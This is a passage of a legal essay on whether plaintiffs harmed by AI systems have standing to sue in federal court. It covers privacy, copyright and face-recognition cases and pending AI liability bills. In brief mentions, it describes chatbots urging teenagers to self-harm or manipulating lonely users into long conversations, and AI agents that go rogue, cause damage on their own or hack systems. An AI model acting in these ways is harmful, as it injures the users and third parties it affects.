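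Courts disagree about when missing information counts as an injury. In *Kelly v. RealPage* (2022), the Third Circuit let renters sue a tenant-screening company that had not given them all the information the Fair Credit Reporting Act entitled them to see. The court treated this as an informational injury and did not require a common-law analogue. A year later, a federal trial judge in Illinois declined to find such an injury sufficient under the same Act.

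### The video privacy case now before the Supreme Court

Salazar also sued Paramount. *Blockbuster-era law governing privacy of video rentals gets a fresh look* (Kunzelman, 2026) reports that he subscribed to a newsletter connected with Paramount's website 247Sports.com, and that he claims the company told Facebook which videos he watched there. The Supreme Court heard the case on October 14, 2026, but had not ruled by early December.

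The question before the Supreme Court is who counts as a "consumer" under the video privacy law, not who has standing. The statute protects anyone who subscribes to "goods or services" from a video provider. Baker Botts' *Supreme Court to Take on Definition of Consumer Under VPPA* explains that the Sixth Circuit read this to mean audiovisual goods or services, so a newsletter subscriber could not sue. The Second Circuit had read the phrase more broadly in Salazar's suit against the NBA.

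Observers disagreed about where the justices were leaning after the argument. Ford (2026), in *The Supreme Court Is Leaning Toward a Digital Privacy Victory*, thought they would probably side with Salazar, while Law360's *Justices Appear Wary Of Broad Reach For Video Privacy Law* described several of them as hesitant. Justice Kagan told Paramount's lawyer that companies could simply ask for consent or "stop selling people's private information". A ruling for Paramount would not change the test for standing, but fewer people could sue under the statute with the best record in Hua's data.

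### Copyright information in AI training data

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 protects copyright management information, such as an article's title and its author's name. A company may not intentionally remove this information if it has "reasonable grounds to know" that doing so would enable or conceal infringement (Crouch, 2024, *Raw Story v. OpenAI*). A winning plaintiff can choose statutory damages of $2,500 to $25,000 per violation. In two suits, news organizations accuse OpenAI of removing this information from their articles before using them to train ChatGPT.

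Raw Story and AlterNet sued OpenAI in February 2024. That November, Judge Colleen McMahon of the federal trial court in Manhattan held that they lacked standing to seek damages or an injunction, as Loeb & Loeb's *Raw Story Media, Inc. v. OpenAI, Inc* (2024) reports. She saw no historical analogue for removing identifying information from a work without distributing it. She also thought the publishers' real grievance was that OpenAI had used their articles without paying.

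Judge Jed Rakoff, of the same court, let a nearly identical claim by the news site The Intercept go ahead. Loeb & Loeb's *Intercept Media Inc. v. Open AI Inc* (2025) quotes his reasoning that the 1998 law protects "the same incentives to create that justify traditional copyright". He concluded that violating it causes the same kind of harm as infringement. ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog that tracks AI lawsuits, found it curious that Rakoff did not mention McMahon's decision. Both judges applied *TransUnion*, but they disagreed because McMahon looked for the harm in the missing bylines themselves, while Rakoff looked at the interest that bylines serve.

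In a later motion, Raw Story pointed out that every other group of plaintiffs in the combined litigation against OpenAI had survived a challenge to its standing on such claims. But Judge Sidney Stein, who had taken over the cases, refused to reconsider McMahon's dismissal.

On December 4, 2026, the Second Circuit revived the suit and ordered the trial court to let the publishers amend their complaint. Unauthorized copying is a traditional injury, and according to Raw Story (2026), which was on the winning side, the court accepted that OpenAI's alleged method of removing the information, text extraction, involved copying the articles without permission.

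The vote was two to one. Faisal (2026), in *US Appeals Court Revives Raw Story's Copyright Case Against OpenAI*, reports that Judge Richard Wesley's majority opinion left "for another day" whether removing the information is an injury in itself. The majority found standing through an old harm, so it did not have to decide whether the newer one that Congress identified in 1998 would have been enough. The decision is therefore a victory for publishers but clarifies little about Congress's power to define injuries.

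Judge Dennis Jacobs, dissenting, argued that the publishers would have suffered the same harm if their bylines had stayed attached. He has a point, since OpenAI could have copied the articles either way and paid nothing for them. The majority's answer depends on the technical detail that the removal process itself makes a copy. On Jacobs's view, a person hurt by an AI system could sue under a labeling or record-keeping law only if the violation of that law caused the harm.

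### Face recognition

The two best-known appeals rulings on face recognition came shortly before *TransUnion*, and both concerned the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act. The Act requires companies to get consent before collecting face scans, and provides damages of $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one.

In *Patel v. Facebook* (2019), Illinois users objected to software that analyzed their photographs, made a template of each face and suggested whom to tag. The Ninth Circuit held that creating a template without consent invades a person's private affairs, an injury much like those covered by older privacy torts, and it let the class action proceed. Facebook later settled for $650 million.

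*Thornley v. Clearview AI* (2021) reached the opposite result, though its facts sound worse. Clearview had gathered billions of photographs from the internet and sold police a tool for identifying the people in them. The plaintiffs wanted to keep their case in state court, so they relied only on the Act's ban on profiting from biometric data and limited their class to people who had suffered no injury beyond the violation. Clearview moved the case to federal court, where the Seventh Circuit accepted the plaintiffs' description of their class and found no standing.

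The rulings in *Patel* and *Thornley* conflict less than their results suggest, because the plaintiffs in *Patel* described an invasion of privacy, while those in *Thornley* deliberately alleged no injury. *TransUnion* has not settled the question of standing under the Illinois law, and later decisions have split nearly evenly. *Patel*'s comparison with intrusion fits Kavanaugh's list of traditional harms, but a company could reply that analyzing a photograph someone has posted for her friends is not much of an intrusion.

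### Software that records conversations

California's 1967 Invasion of Privacy Act was aimed at wiretaps. It now supports claims against websites that track visitors and against AI products that listen to calls, with damages of $5,000 per violation. In 2020 the Ninth Circuit treated a violation of the act as a concrete injury in itself. After *TransUnion*, trial judges in California disagreed about whether that was still correct.

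In *Lightoller v. JetBlue Airways* (2023), a judge found no concrete injury and dismissed a suit over software that had recorded a visitor's search for flight prices. In *James v. Walt Disney Co.* (2023), another judge thought the Ninth Circuit's earlier ruling had survived *TransUnion*, and found a concrete injury where the data included searches and purchases that the company could tie to particular people. The Ninth Circuit moved toward the stricter approach in *Popa v. Microsoft* (2025), a suit under a similar Pennsylvania law. Microsoft's software had recorded a woman's clicks on a pet-supply website, and the court found nothing in them private enough to resemble a traditional privacy injury.

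Suits over AI recording have so far also raised questions besides standing. In *Ambriz v. Google* (2025), a federal judge in California let customers proceed with claims that Google's software had listened to their service calls with companies such as Verizon. The parties mainly disputed whether Google counted as an outside eavesdropper or merely as a tool of the company on the line.

If courts follow *Popa*, standing will often depend on what the software recorded. A person who told a chatbot about an illness or a failing marriage could compare her injury to eavesdropping on a private conversation if her words went to an outside company without her consent. Someone who asked the same chatbot about a refund would have a much weaker argument for standing, even though the company broke the same law.

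## Which AI and privacy bills define injuries in a way that would hold?

A right to sue over an AI system is of little use in federal court unless it is tied to a harm that judges recognize. Sponsors of AI and privacy bills have tried four approaches: listing the harms that count, putting a price on using data without consent, letting people sue over any violation, and declaring every violation an injury. Congress has not enacted any of these bills. Those from 2025 will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its current term ends in early January 2027.

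### Listing the harms

The U.S. *AI LEAD Act* would treat AI systems as products and make developers pay for harm caused by a careless design, a missing warning or a dangerous defect. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the bill in September 2025. *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, by the law firm Leake & Andersson, traces the bill partly to a model law from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that drafts bills for state legislators.

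The bill's definition of harm covers physical injury, property damage and financial loss. It also covers reputational injury, emotional distress, and any "distortion of a person's behavior that would be highly offensive to a reasonable person".

Reputational injury is the safest of the intangible harms because Kavanaugh named it in *TransUnion*, though a plaintiff would still have to show that someone received the false statement. Courts have also compensated people for decades for emotional distress caused by outrageous conduct, so a teenager whom a chatbot urged to hurt himself would have a good analogue in those cases. Kavanaugh left open whether being upset only from learning of a risk counts as an injury.

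Distortion of behavior is the hardest to defend. It might cover a lonely user whom a chatbot manipulates into hours of conversation. In privacy law, courts use the phrase "highly offensive to a reasonable person" to decide whether prying or publicity is bad enough to justify a suit. The phrase would screen out trivial complaints, but the historical test depends on the kind of harm, not how bad it is. The closest old wrongs are probably fraud, which normally requires a false statement, and undue influence, which courts have mostly used to cancel wills and contracts. A judge who requires an element-for-element match would probably find none. Under the kind-of-harm test, the user could argue that both doctrines protect people's ability to make their own decisions.

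As a further safeguard, the bill offers no fixed sum. A plaintiff must prove that the developer's fault or the product's defect was a "proximate cause" of her harm, which is a closer link than standing requires. Most people who could win under the bill would therefore have standing too. The bill also forbids contract terms that waive users' rights and lets individuals sue over them. That provision is weaker, because someone who merely finds such a term in a chatbot's fine print has lost nothing.

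### Does the bill articulate a chain of causation?

Few plaintiffs can show exactly what went wrong inside an AI model. The AI LEAD Act would let a court infer that a defect caused the harm "without proof of a specific defect" if the incident is of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect and other causes are not solely responsible for it. Judges already apply this rule to ordinary products, so the owner of a new toaster that bursts into flames does not have to identify the faulty wire.

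The inference only partly fits Kennedy's statement that Congress can articulate chains of causation. Judges devised it as a rule of evidence, and it contains no finding by Congress about what causes what. A plaintiff would still have to show what ordinarily happens when a model is defective, and courts have much less experience with chatbots than with household appliances. Congress could help by making a finding about what defective models ordinarily do. The bill's findings include the deaths of several teenagers after a chatbot exploited them, but not the design choices responsible.

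A less conspicuous clause in the bill comes closer to Kennedy's idea. It treats a product that violates a safety law as defective with respect to the risks the law was meant to reduce. Suppose another statute required companion chatbots to pass a test of whether they encourage self-harm, and a company released one that had not passed. A user who then hurt himself at the chatbot's urging would not have to prove separately that it was defective, though he would still have to prove that the defect caused his injury. Congress would link the violation to a particular danger, and only someone who was actually harmed could sue.

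### A fixed sum for using data without consent

In July 2025, Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act* (reproduced in the AGORA archive of AI laws). It would create a federal tort claim against anyone who "appropriates, uses, collects, processes, sells, or otherwise exploits" a person's data without express, prior consent. The victim could recover the greatest of her actual losses, three times the profits from the use, or $1,000, plus punitive damages.

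The definition of data is broad and includes location, face scans, browsing history, IP addresses, inferences about a person, and any copyrighted work an individual created. Training a generative AI system counts as a use, and so does generating content that imitates someone's data.

The bill clearly identifies who may sue, which was one of Kennedy's two conditions. It is much vaguer about the injury, and calling the violation a tort would not settle whether the injury is concrete. A novelist whose book a company copied for training has suffered a traditional injury. A singer whose voice a model imitates could cite the century-old privacy tort of using a person's name or likeness without permission. But someone whose IP address passed through a company's software would probably fail, like the woman in *Popa* whose clicks Microsoft recorded.

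Congress could make the bill more likely to hold up in court by reserving the $1,000 for copying, imitation and disclosure, and leaving routine processing to regulators. The California Consumer Privacy Act has a similar structure and one of the best records in Hua's data.

### Discrimination, skipped tests and missing notices

The *Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025*, a U.S. House bill sponsored by Representative Yvette Clarke, a New York Democrat, would forbid companies to use algorithms that discriminate in hiring, housing, lending, health care and other important decisions. People who lose a job or a loan because of such an algorithm have a tangible injury, and *TransUnion* cited discriminatory treatment as an intangible injury that can give people standing to sue. Suits over discrimination itself should therefore survive challenges to standing.

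Section 403 goes much further, giving the right to sue to "any individual or class of individuals alleging a violation" of any of the bill's three main titles. A court can award triple damages or $15,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Those titles also require companies to evaluate an algorithm before using it, to hire an independent auditor if harm is plausible, and to give people notice. The bill defines harm as a more than trivial adverse effect of certain kinds, but section 403 does not require a plaintiff to have suffered any.

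Suppose an employer never evaluates its hiring program, but the program is fair. Under section 403, an applicant who got the job could still sue for $15,000. A federal court would almost certainly dismiss her case, because she alleges the kind of bare procedural violation that *Spokeo* excluded. A person who never applied would have an even weaker case, because the skipped evaluation affected her no more than it affected everyone else, which is the problem the Court found with the "any person" provision in *Lujan*.

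The bill requires people to notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and their state's attorney general before they sue, and gives those officials 60 days to decide whether to join the case. This partly answers Kavanaugh's worry that private plaintiffs would take over the executive branch's role. But neither official can stop the suit, and notifying them does not give standing to a plaintiff who has no injury.

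An older House bill, Representative Doris Matsui's *Algorithmic Justice and Online Platform Transparency Act* (2021), was more careful about which violations individuals could sue over. It would have let them sue only over discrimination and interference with voting, for $2,500 or their actual losses. The government would have enforced the bill's rules on notices, record-keeping and safe algorithms.

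Matsui's bill also included a finding that platforms often use algorithms without adequate testing, "which has resulted in discrimination in housing, lending, job advertising" and other areas. This finding describes a chain of causation in Kennedy's sense, but the bill did not let individuals sue over a lack of testing. Clarke's bill lets them sue but has no findings.

A stronger bill would include a finding that skipping bias tests leads to unfair rejections, and would let members of the affected groups sue if an untested program rejected them. The employer could defend itself by proving that a test would have made no difference. Each plaintiff would have a real injury, the lost job, and would need Congress's help only to show that skipping the test caused it. *TransUnion* is less of an obstacle here because it concerned injury, not causation. Still, the Supreme Court has not decided how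 much weight such a finding deserves in a suit against a private company.

### Declaring every violation an injury

Some sponsors have tried to settle standing in the bill itself. The Consumer Online Privacy Rights Act, which Senator Maria Cantwell introduced in 2019, had an injury-in-fact clause under which any violation involving a person's data would count as a concrete injury to that person.

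After *TransUnion*, this clause would probably not be enough to establish standing. It might help in a close case, as evidence that Congress considered the harm serious, but a bare declaration gives a judge no reason to agree. A finding, supported by testimony, that false fraud warnings led people to lose jobs would be more persuasive than a sentence stating that every false warning is an injury.

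### What a class could collect

A lot of money can depend on these choices. Suppose a hiring platform's AI model wrongly flags 10,000 applicants as frauds, and the platform sends 2,000 of the flags to employers. A statute provides $1,000 for each false flag, so the applicants claim $10 million.

Under *TransUnion*, the 2,000 people whose flags reached employers could compare their injury to defamation and collect $2 million. The other 8,000 would get nothing in federal court unless they could show some other harm. This split is realistic because about 23 percent of the class in *TransUnion* had standing.

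The $2 million could fall further, to $1.5 million, if 500 of the flags went into employers' databases where no person ever read them and a strict court found that the platform had therefore never published them. It could rise if some of the 8,000 proved that they knew about their flags and suffered serious distress, and the court accepted the distress as an injury.

Raising the damages for each injured person would be a better way to recover the missing $8 million than an injury-in-fact clause, because Congress has firmer control over the amount of damages. If it set them at $5,000 for each flag sent to an employer, the total would again be $10 million, and all of it would go to people with a recognized injury. Congress could also require platforms to record who received each flag and give that record to the applicant, which would supply the proof that most of the class in *TransUnion* lacked.

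### Are private suits a good idea?

Supporters of private suits argue that regulators cannot police the industry by themselves. In *Hawley, Blumenthal Unveil Bipartisan Bill Empowering Working Americans to Sue Big Tech*, from the Office of Senator Hawley, Blumenthal calls for giving consumers legal tools, "not relying on government enforcement alone". Durbin says in *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from the same office, that letting victims sue "will force AI companies to develop their products with safety in mind". Clarke's bill would let the FTC hire up to 500 more people to work on algorithms, but would also give individuals a right to sue.

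Opponents worry about the volume and cost of litigation. According to The Fulcrum, a White House policy framework urges Congress to avoid open-ended liability that could generate excessive lawsuits, and to rely on existing agencies such as the FTC. AI makes this concern more serious because one system can affect many people. If a company trained a model on posts by 100 million Americans without their consent, the $1,000 minimum in Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would come to $100 billion, however slight the harm to each person. A company may settle a weak case to avoid even a small chance of such a verdict.

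The administration does not object to all lawsuits. *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the administration prefers lawsuits to new rules as a way of keeping AI safe, but that experts doubt whether existing law covers AI agents that go rogue. The administration can consistently prefer lawsuits to rules and still object to some lawsuits if the ones it has in mind are brought by people with provable losses.

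The objection about cost supports limiting fixed sums, but it is a weak reason to abolish private suits. The Fair Debt Collection Practices Act already caps what a class can collect in statutory damages at $500,000 or 1 percent of the debt collector's net worth, whichever is less. A cap for AI companies might need to be higher to deter them, but it would keep damages from growing without limit as a system gains users.

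### Where Congress stands

In October 2026, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, one of two proposals that month responding to AI agents that cause damage on their own. Targeted News Service says the bill would hold developers accountable for harms their agents cause. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that it would make it easier for third parties to sue. How much it would help people with intangible injuries depends on which harms it covers.

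Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a bill to make the operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). It would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Developers would be liable if they knew or should have known that an agent could hack and did not take reasonable precautions (葉, 2026, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*). The Act already lets victims sue, but usually only if they have lost at least $5,000, so most who can sue have a financial injury that gives them standing.

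The Trump America AI Act, a Republican draft from March 2026, would require developers to prevent foreseeable harm and would move AI law toward product liability, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). The SECURE Data Act, a Republican federal privacy bill, contains no private right of action.

Democrats will take control of Congress in January 2027. *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters article in Claims Journal, reports that Trahan will push for independent testing of leading AI models and for a law clarifying when companies are liable. The bills are unlikely to become law while President Trump is in office, because he has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory rules and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Democrats could try to attach AI rules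 to bills that Congress must pass each year. If they require testing, they will have to decide who may sue when a company skips it.

### What remains if a definition fails

People without standing in federal court may still be able to sue in state court, because Article III does not bind state courts, even when they apply federal law. Thomas pointed out in his *TransUnion* dissent that the company's victory might therefore do it little good, since state courts could become the only place to bring such claims. The 8,000 applicants whose flags were not sent could try to recover their $8 million there.

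A plaintiff's success in state court would depend on the state. The Illinois Supreme Court held in *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019) that people can sue under the state's biometric privacy law without showing any harm beyond the violation. That is why the plaintiffs in *Thornley* fought to stay out of federal court, and they succeeded because the court ruled that they lacked standing there. Other states impose injury requirements.

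Drafters can make it easier to sue in state court by expressly allowing it. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill does so, and Clarke's bill allows suits in "any court of competent jurisdiction". The AI LEAD Act mentions only federal district courts. State courts can usually hear federal claims unless Congress excludes them, but an express provision would avoid a dispute over whether Congress had done so.

State legislatures can also pass AI laws, although Congress may restrict them. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a bipartisan draft from June 2026 that would bar states for three years from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". A state law about how employers use a hiring program might survive such a ban, because it regulates use rather than development.

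The federal government can sue over a violation of its own laws without finding an injured person, which avoids the problem of private standing. Clarke's bill would also let state attorneys general seek $15,000 per violation or 4 percent of a company's average annual revenue, whichever is greater. Government lawsuits are the most reliable way to enforce testing and record-keeping rules, but victims have to depend on officials to act.

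Congress could also let a private person sue on the government's behalf for a share of the recovery. The Supreme Court held that such plaintiffs have standing in *Vermont Agency of Natural Resources v. United States ex rel. Stevens* (2000). Jonathan Stevens accused his former employer, a state agency, of overcharging the federal government. He had lost nothing himself, and the Court held that the prospect of a reward was not an injury. But it concluded that Congress had assigned him part of the government's claim, so he could rely on the government's injury. The Court ruled against him anyway because the statute did not allow such suits against a state.

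Letting people sue on the government's behalf works best when the government has lost money. If a company sold a federal agency an AI system and lied about having tested it, an employee who knew could already sue under the False Claims Act and typically keep 15 to 30 percent of the recovery. A law that allowed such suits over harm to the public, with no loss to the Treasury, would go beyond the facts of *Stevens*. It would also face a constitutional objection that three justices, including Thomas and Kavanaugh, raised in 2023. They wrote that there are substantial arguments that suits on the government's behalf violate Article II, because they let someone outside the executive branch use the government's power to enforce the law.
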